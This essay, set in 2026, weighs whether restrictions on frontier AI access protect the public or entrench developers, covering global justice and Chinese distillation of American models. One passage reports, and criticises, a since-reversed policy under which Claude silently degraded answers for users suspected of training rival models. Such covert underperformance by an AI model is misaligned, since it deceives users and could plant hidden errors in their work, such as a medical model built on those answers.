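A restriction can protect the public and also make money for the company that imposes it. Amodei, who is fairly open about this tension, wants other developers to copy Anthropic's safety practices. He says they do so more readily when Anthropic leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. He also says the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead to do what it thought right. Mowshowitz (2026) judges the record mixed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing itself. Mowshowitz adds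 that a company can set a good example from second place, and Amodei concedes that this is possible to some extent.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that first called for a slowdown, mentions that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules for a company's own benefit. One test of such an accusation is whether the company would keep the restriction even if it lost money by doing so. Anthropic's pause on general release passes this test today and is good evidence of sincerity, because the company could be selling what it holds back. But if Patel is right that sales will matter less as models become more useful in research, withholding a model will become a smaller sacrifice, and by 2028 it could be poor evidence of sincerity.

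Another Anthropic policy looks worse. It let the company degrade some answers, without saying so, for users who seemed to be training a competing AI system. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay on the computer scientist Andy Konwinski's website, recounts that researchers objected to the secrecy and Anthropic reversed the policy.

There is a safety argument for stopping people from copying a model, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it doesn't justify doing so secretly. Suppose a university team uses Claude to label 10,000 examples for a small medical model, and Anthropic's system mistakes the team for a rival. If Claude openly refused, the team would lose an afternoon and switch to another provider. If Claude silently gave worse answers, the team might build the errors into its model and discover them only when the model failed. The secrecy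 would do nothing to protect patients, though it might hinder a competitor. By contrast, users saw a notice when Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request.

Motives are also hard to separate when several leading companies want to slow down together. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders reached an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

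Subscribers have a real interest in whether companies agree to improve their products more slowly, because the companies can save money while customers pay the same for less. But a developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, so an agreement might be the only way to make a slowdown work. Unlike withholding models from the public, slowing development can also narrow the insiders' lead. If the public gets models six months late and capability doubles every eight months instead of every four, insiders' models are 1.7 times as capable as the public's instead of 2.8 times, although everyone waits longer for new abilities.

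Whether a slowdown in AI development entrenches the leaders depends on its terms. A rule that allowed only today's four largest developers to train frontier models would protect them from newcomers, but a waiting period that applied only to frontier models would give newcomers time to catch up. A public law could set such terms without a private deal between rivals. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

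### The complaint of domination

Some objections to a gatekeeper don't depend on its motives. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, regard domination itself as a loss of freedom. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never gives a harsh order, the slave has to hope that he stays kind, and has good reason to flatter him. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) is the best-known modern defence of this view.

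Suppose the small hospital applied for access in October and got it. Its engineer now has the tool she needed, and Anthropic treats her well. But the company can still withdraw access at its "sole discretion", so the hospital may keep quiet if it disagrees with Anthropic about a public question. On the republican view, that power already makes the hospital less free, even if Anthropic would never have punished it for speaking. Wider access alone doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because more people come to depend on the same company.

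*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* makes the same objection to the policy on rivals. It accepts that the people who run the leading companies are mostly thoughtful and that the dangers of AI are real, but it criticizes Anthropic because "they assumed the decision was theirs to make."

The republican complaint is about unchecked power, so it doesn't apply equally to every safety restriction, though each one requires somebody with the power to refuse. A shopkeeper can also turn a customer away, but the customer can go to another shop, and the law forbids some reasons for refusal. A developer's power over a user is worse when the user has nowhere else to go and nobody can make the developer explain itself. Open-weight models provide an alternative if they are good enough for the job. Moving the decision to a government doesn't help if officials can also act without giving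 reasons, as they did in June.

The essay proposes building a research commons as an alternative, with its own large supply of computing power, access to the strongest models, and a mix of public and charitable money. It acknowledges that even a well-funded commons wouldn't match the budgets of the largest companies, but scientists would have somewhere to go without joining one of them. The commons could also help with safety, because restricting access to a model limits who can check the reasons for the restriction. If only Anthropic's staff and a few evaluators can test a model, almost everyone else has to trust their assessment of the danger.

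### Signs of entrenchment

A restriction is more likely to protect the public than to entrench insiders if it has four features:

- **An end date.** It lapses on a set day unless someone renews it on fresh evidence.
- **A stated danger.** Outsiders can tell what would show that the danger has passed, and insiders accept the same limits wherever the danger applies to them.
- **No private gain.** Those who impose the restriction don't profit from its continuing.
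- **A way to contest it.** The people it excludes can challenge it before someone other than the gatekeeper.

A restriction's end date matters most when progress is fast, because each month of delay then leaves outsiders further behind. Project Glasswing responded to a clear danger with a plausible plan for reducing it, but it began without a public date on which access would widen. With such a date, a developer could still extend the restriction if release would be dangerous, but it would have to prove that the restriction was still needed.

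Hardly any restriction fully meets the third condition. Anthropic gained customers and influence from Glasswing, for example, although it also offered credits towards the cost. A more realistic condition is that the gatekeeper gives up any advantage it doesn't need for safety. The 14-day wait does this on a small scale. Patel's rule would do more, because the developer would get nothing for its research until the public had got something too. By this standard, keeping a model for internal use only is the most suspect arrangement. It has no natural end and gives the developer the largest advantage. If the stated reason is that nobody can control the model, it also still allows use inside the developer, where loss of control could do the most damage.

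On the fourth condition, Amodei wants the government to be able to block both public releases and internal use, through a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, because the science of measuring AI risk is still poor. Contested judgements make the public reasons and appeals that Daniels and Sabin asked for even more important.

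A restriction can lack some of these features and still be right, and in the first days of an emergency it may lack all of them. The longer it stays in force without them, the less the original danger explains why it remains.

### How wide release can concentrate power

Defenders of restrictions reasonably reply that releasing a capability to everyone can also concentrate power in the hands of whoever misuses it first. Suppose 1,000 organisations get access on the same day to a model that can break into payment systems. Most of them need 30 days to repair their own systems. One group attacks on the first day, steals a large sum and spends it on computing power to run more agents. A month later that group is far ahead, even though everyone started with equal access. If the developer had given the payment companies the model 30 days earlier, the attack might have failed, leaving power more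 evenly spread.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, suggests that discoveries like the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz weighs the dangers of leaving the most powerful AI to a few against those of spreading it among many.

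The reply is strongest where attackers can act much faster than defenders and one success would give them a lasting advantage. It has little force for a model that explains leases or proves theorems. Even for hacking, it supports giving defenders a head start of roughly the time they need for repairs, which is 30 days in the example. The reply gives the developer no reason to use the same model for its own profit during that time.

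Restricting a model to insiders for safety also assumes that the insiders won't misuse it. A company with an unreleased model and a long lead has a better opportunity to misuse it than anyone outside, and so does a single employee or official who gains control of it. Vetting customers doesn't protect against misuse by insiders. If nobody outside the company can see what the model is doing there, the public may learn of the misuse only after the insiders' advantage has become too large to undo.

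## What is owed to people in countries that are shut out?

In December 2026 the strongest AI models come from American companies, and the strongest open-weight models from Chinese ones. Both governments can therefore do a lot to exclude people in other countries, as the United States did in June when it barred foreign nationals from two models. An American hospital that objected could write to its member of Congress, but a hospital in Nairobi had no comparable way to object.

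Hurel, writing for RUSI, expects the June order to strengthen a push for national AI that had already begun. A British group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Most countries can't afford to build such a model, so the more important question is what they can fairly ask of the countries that can.

### Five arguments for sharing the benefits

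From the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, used obstetric forceps that could save mother and child in a difficult birth. They kept the forceps secret for more than three generations by hiding them in bags and under drapes. Other doctors had nothing like them until 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn made his own similar device public. In 1959 Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

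Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) with these two inventions. They argue that the benefits of advanced technology belong to the world, meaning that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from it. A benefit counts only if a person can use it. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the claim would bind his employer.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh first argue from human rights that people have a claim to a technology if they need it to have enough food, basic health care or schooling, or if it is the best feasible way to provide these. The duty falls first on those people's own state and, if that state fails, passes to others who can help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that most uses of AI are not yet necessary in this way, and that the claim ends once people's rights are met.

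The argument from beneficence has no such upper limit. It holds that anyone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. One objection is that frontier AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small relative to the possible gain. But almost everyone can accept the principle only because it requires so little, and it becomes very demanding if any sacrifice counts as small when the gain is large enough.

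The third argument extends egalitarianism across borders. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a rich country, and neither child chose where to be born. Critics may agree that this is unfair but deny that people who didn't cause it have a duty to correct it. They may also ask why anyone should share technology instead of money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that rich countries are not sending enough money, and that technology strongly affects people's later opportunities.

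Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's fourth argument is that developers owe something to everyone whose work they build on, from the mathematicians who devised binary logic to the miners who dig up rare earths today. Robert Nozick objected to arguments of this kind on the grounds that people owe nothing for benefits they never asked for. But AI developers sought these benefits out, collecting human knowledge on an industrial scale to train their models. It is less clear that every farmer and child has contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think contributions are so widespread and hard to separate that sharing with everyone is the best practical way to give back to those who contributed.

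The last argument is about trade rules and international institutions, and does not depend on how anyone built AI. These rules and institutions shape people's lives everywhere, and hardly anyone can opt out of them. A system with that much power has to be fair to the people under it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the present one is not, for instance because some trade rules protect industries in rich countries at the expense of poorer ones. Those who profit from the system should help remedy the unfairness, and sharing technology is one effective way to do so.

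Together these arguments support a modest conclusion well. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject only an exclusive right to the benefits, and they allow inventors a larger share. They also accept that ordinary sales can meet the claim if prices don't prevent people from using the technology. A Kenyan shopkeeper who can buy useful advice for a few cents may already have much of what she is owed, but a Kenyan hospital probably doesn't if its attackers have a newer model than it does.

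### If sharing also spreads danger

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that developers may have to keep some dual-use knowledge to themselves, but could still provide its benefits through tools and services. An invented example shows why the form of sharing matters. Suppose a country would gain $1 billion a year from a new model if the developer published its weights. A hosted version with filters would bring 80 percent of that gain and spread 10 percent of the danger. Sharing only results, such as software repairs and medicines, would bring 30 percent of the gain and spread no danger. The net benefit depends on how much harm the open weights would be expected to do in a year:

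| What the developer shares | Harm of $100 million | Harm of $2 billion | Harm of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $900 million | −$1 billion | −$9 billion |
| Filtered hosted model | $790 million | $600 million | −$200 million |
| Results only | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |

As the danger grows, the best choice changes from releasing open weights to offering a hosted model, and then to sharing only results. If some results are safe to share, sharing them is better than sharing nothing.

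The argument from beneficence depends directly on these figures. Human rights support both sides, because people also have a right to physical security, which a model that helps someone start an epidemic threatens. The argument from birth may even favour a restriction, since an epidemic would probably kill the most people where hospitals are weakest. But the original unfairness would remain, and somebody would still have to reduce it by other means. People who contributed knowledge would also still be owed something in return, although developers can't provide it by publishing methods of attack. Danger affects the argument from the world economy least, because rich countries could meet their obligation with money or fairer trade rules.

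None of the five gives anyone a right to the most dangerous capabilities. But they give grounds to object when a developer or government cites those capabilities to justify withholding harmless ones, such as help with school lessons.

### A state's duty to its own citizens

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), until about thirty years ago philosophers writing about economic inequality tended to consider only people in the same state. Some still think justice demands much more within a state than between states. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel argues that a state must justify to its citizens the inequalities its laws produce, because it forces them to obey those laws and claims to act in their name. In his view, it has no such relationship with people abroad. In a passage that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote,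 Nagel accepts "some minimal concern" for people who face starvation or early death from preventable disease, but this falls far short of a duty to share every advantage.

John Rawls imagined two equally rich countries in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). One industrialises, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be unacceptable to tax the first country to benefit the second. A country that spent heavily on chips and universities could make the same argument about AI to other rich countries that chose to spend their money differently, but not to Malawi, which never had the choice.

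The case for putting citizens first is much stronger when the technology is dangerous. People depend on their own government for protection and can't easily get it from another. If the United States let a hacking model be used abroad and criminals shut down American hospitals with it, the government would have failed the people it has the clearest duty to protect. The criminals would probably attack hospitals elsewhere too, so withholding the model can also protect foreigners. On this view, a state need not share its advantages with people abroad, though it must not harm them.

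Even a state that accepts only a duty not to harm foreigners should make sure they get security warnings and fixes. If open models catch up in hacking skill after six or seven months, attackers everywhere will get that skill. American banks that had early access will have used the time to repair their systems, so attackers may turn to Portuguese banks that had no early access. The companies that developed the capability, and the government that limited the head start to Americans, would then have helped put the Portuguese banks in greater danger.

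Taking a model away from people who rely on it is closer to harming them than never offering it would be, because they may have given up other ways of doing the work. Except in an emergency, a government that cuts off a foreign clinic's access to a model should therefore give the clinic enough notice to replace it.

The view justifies serving a country's own hospitals first when a developer can supply only a few. It gives much less support to refusing an allied country's hospital that would pass the same checks when the developer can supply it as well, and none to using access to bargain in trade talks.

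### An institute for spreading innovations

*Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (Buchanan, Cole and Keohane, 2011) is mainly about medicines and biomedical enhancement, but it identifies wrongs that AI could also cause. It starts from extreme deprivation, which nearly every theory of justice condemns if people neither chose nor deserved it, and does not try to settle which theory is right. It then adds two wrongs that can happen to people who are not poor: domination through unequal political power and exclusion from important forms of cooperation.

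Their example of exclusion is a society in which most people have enhanced their ability to think and communicate, and work together in ways others can't follow. The unenhanced would in effect be newly disabled, and as entitled to complain as a wheelchair user who can't get into a courthouse. Something similar could happen to whole countries. If large buyers negotiated only through AI agents, a Kenyan tea exporter without a capable agent might lose customers even if its tea was as good as ever.

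Banning such innovations would be a poor remedy, in their view, because nobody can reliably predict their effects and the research would move to countries with fewer rules. They proposed a treaty organisation, the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, to spread innovations faster. It would award prizes and grants, but its main power would be to authorise compulsory licences, which let other firms make a patented product without the owner's consent. It would act in stages:

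1. The institute puts a product that is spreading too slowly on a watchlist and tells its maker privately.
2. If nothing improves, it warns the maker in public.
3. It publishes a proposed licence for a particular country and period, and takes comments for perhaps 45 or 60 days.
4. An assembly votes on the proposal.
5. The maker gets a last chance to change its policy before the country decides whether to issue the licence.

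A licence might last from one to ten years. The institute would pay the patent holder a fair price, set below the full monopoly value. Paying nothing would discourage research for the poor, while paying the full value would reward the behaviour the institute wants to change.

The assembly might have 32 members, with eight each from rich countries, developing countries, charities and similar organisations, and patent-holding firms. Immediate action would need a large majority overall and a simple majority in three of the four groups. If the overall requirement were two-thirds, action would need 22 votes. The developing countries and charities would have 16 between them, so they would need six more, including at least five from either the rich countries or the firms. But the firms could not block a licence alone.

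Buchanan, Cole and Keohane expected the institute to use this power rarely, because the threat alone would persuade most companies to lower their prices. The Medicines Patent Pool negotiates voluntary licences for cheaper versions of medicines, and Liu (2023) similarly concludes that companies are more willing to share through it when they know a government could compel them to. Liu adds that voluntary licences alone could not meet poorer countries' need for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments.

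### From patents to hosted models

Inventors must publish how an invention works to patent it, so a competent manufacturer with a licence can often start making it. A licence for Mythos 5.2 would be useless without the model's weights, which are secret. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane allow for extra payments when a patent holder has essential knowledge it hasn't published. But a developer that handed over these weights would also give away the hacking capabilities it is trying to restrict, and it could never take the weights back.

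The institute was also meant to deal with monopoly prices, on the assumption that each extra dose costs little to make. That assumption fails for large models, and a country with a free licence to a model would still need a data centre to run it. Countries without drug factories have a similar problem. Trade rules let them import copies made abroad under a special export licence, but Igbokwe and Tosato (2023) call these licences a failure and argue that, under the present rules, countries can use them effectively only by buying together. Small countries could also buy computing power together.

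Another difficulty is that licensing would be slow. The assembly would meet once a year, and the comment and grace periods would add months. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in seven months, so a model would probably be out of date by the time its licence arrived.

The most serious difference is that a country that wants cheaper medicine can issue the licence itself, whereas a hosted model usually runs on machines in another country, whose government can forbid the service. The institute would leave final decisions to its member states, so it could have criticised the June order but not overturned it.

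The institute's procedures would suit AI restrictions better than its licences would. Excluded countries could vote on whether a restriction should continue, receive a published answer to their objections and appeal to a tribunal. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane also wanted to penalise states that punish a country, for example by withdrawing aid, for using a licence. The same rule could protect a country that contests a restriction. A modified institute could authorise a service instead of a licence that transfers the product. The developer would keep the weights on secure machines and answer requests at a fair price, for uses that its own government had agreed were safe.

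### Sharing access, results or the means to build

Leicht suggests that allies of the United States could secure frontier models by offering American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contract that guarantees access. Suppose a company has spent $5 billion on a data centre in Portugal. If it breaks the contract, Portugal can cut off the power and the company may lose most of that money. The company therefore has a strong reason to lobby against any order from Washington to break the contract.

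That makes access more secure but can't guarantee it, since in June Anthropic had to comply at once. Leicht intends the plan mainly for countries with spare energy and money. A country like Malawi would have little to offer, so the countries with the strongest claims based on need would be the least likely to get access.

A country can benefit from shared results without having to bargain for them. When a company repairs a flaw in a widely used operating system, the patch protects a clinic in Malawi as well as a bank in New York. But somebody has to look for the flaws, and an American developer may never examine a records system that only Malawian clinics use. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, which is dangerous for a clinic that needs a month to install it. If AI discovers a malaria drug and the drug's owner charges more than patients can afford, the drug itself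 would be a good case for Buchanan, Cole and Keohane's institute as they first proposed it.

Recipients of results also have no say over which problems the developer works on. Open models are attractive mainly because a country can adapt them for itself. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, calls openness "a path to long-term independence". The Tony Blair Institute argues that openness lets middle powers build their own capabilities without trying to develop the most advanced models themselves. RUSI's Hurel lists regional projects, including Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, and notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

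A country needs more than a published model. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) points out that adopting open models saves money and effort but doesn't by itself give people the knowledge to steer or replace a system. A country that builds everything on Qwen depends on Alibaba to publish the next version, although nobody can take away the copies it already has.

The permanence of open weights also worries people focused on safety. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, Amodei told Congress about three years ago that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". For a country that the United States has just cut off, permanence is the main advantage. Open weights are the best remedy for translation, teaching and most medical advice, where permanent access matters a lot and misuse could do little harm. For the strongest hacking and biology capabilities,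 sharing results is safer than releasing weights.

An international fund could pay for any of these. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention a call by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, for a global AI fund, and a proposed "Windfall Trust" that would spend part of the profits from advanced AI for everyone's benefit. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane give a reason to doubt such plans: in 1970 rich countries pledged to try to spend 0.7 percent of their national product on aid by the mid-1970s, but in 2007 only five small European countries were spending more than that. So a poor country would be wise to prefer repairs and model weights today to a share of future profits.

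### The dispute over distillation

Some developers whom the United States tries to hold back are using American models to train their own. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, has become a mainstream industrial practice in China, partly to offset these limits. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because a team pays once for an American model's answer to a hard question, then uses that answer repeatedly to train its own model.

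Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on whoever makes the next breakthrough.

Other efforts were much larger and involved deception. Just Security reports that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like those of ordinary heavy users.

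The US government regards this as a form of theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese groups of such campaigns, though he also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency jointly said that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy, as CyberScoop reports. The government also has a security argument. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes an earlier Reuters review, which found that the researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for this training.

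In July, after Americans accused Moonshot of distilling their models to build Kimi K3, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese AI companies had distilled American models at all, while calling the practice widespread in both countries, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Those two claims are hard to reconcile. The papers that Reuters found also contradict the denial, since Alibaba's own researchers described training Qwen models on material from GPT-4.

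The ministry also defended the practice in September, calling distillation a normal and neutral technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it accused the United States of trying to keep others from the "inclusive sharing" of AI's achievements. It offered talks but threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. When officials from both countries met in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side had said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment.

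Distillation itself is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. It's uncertain how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Companies with plenty of chips also use distillation because it saves money, so exclusion isn't the only reason for it. But limits on chips make it more valuable to Chinese developers, and so tend to encourage the copying that Washington complains about.

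"Inclusive sharing" sounds much like Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's claim. Chinese open models have brought strong AI to people whom Californian developers weren't trying to serve, and someone who smuggled out the Chamberlens' forceps would have saved many lives. But forceps, unlike AI, could not be used to attack a hospital, and a general claim to benefit from AI doesn't entitle Moonshot to open thousands of fake accounts. If American developers respond to the fraud with stricter checks on foreign customers, honest companies abroad will find it harder to get access.

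Developers could offer a lawful alternative by licensing their models' answers on safe subjects, such as crop diseases, school lessons and translation into languages with few speakers. An agricultural college in Malawi could train a small model on 10,000 such answers and run it on its own computers, where it would keep working even if the American government cut off access. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane's compulsory licence would suit these answers better than whole models, because answers are easy to copy and the developer could leave out the dangerous ones. This would not satisfy Moonshot, which wants to match the whole model, but the college has a much stronger claim.
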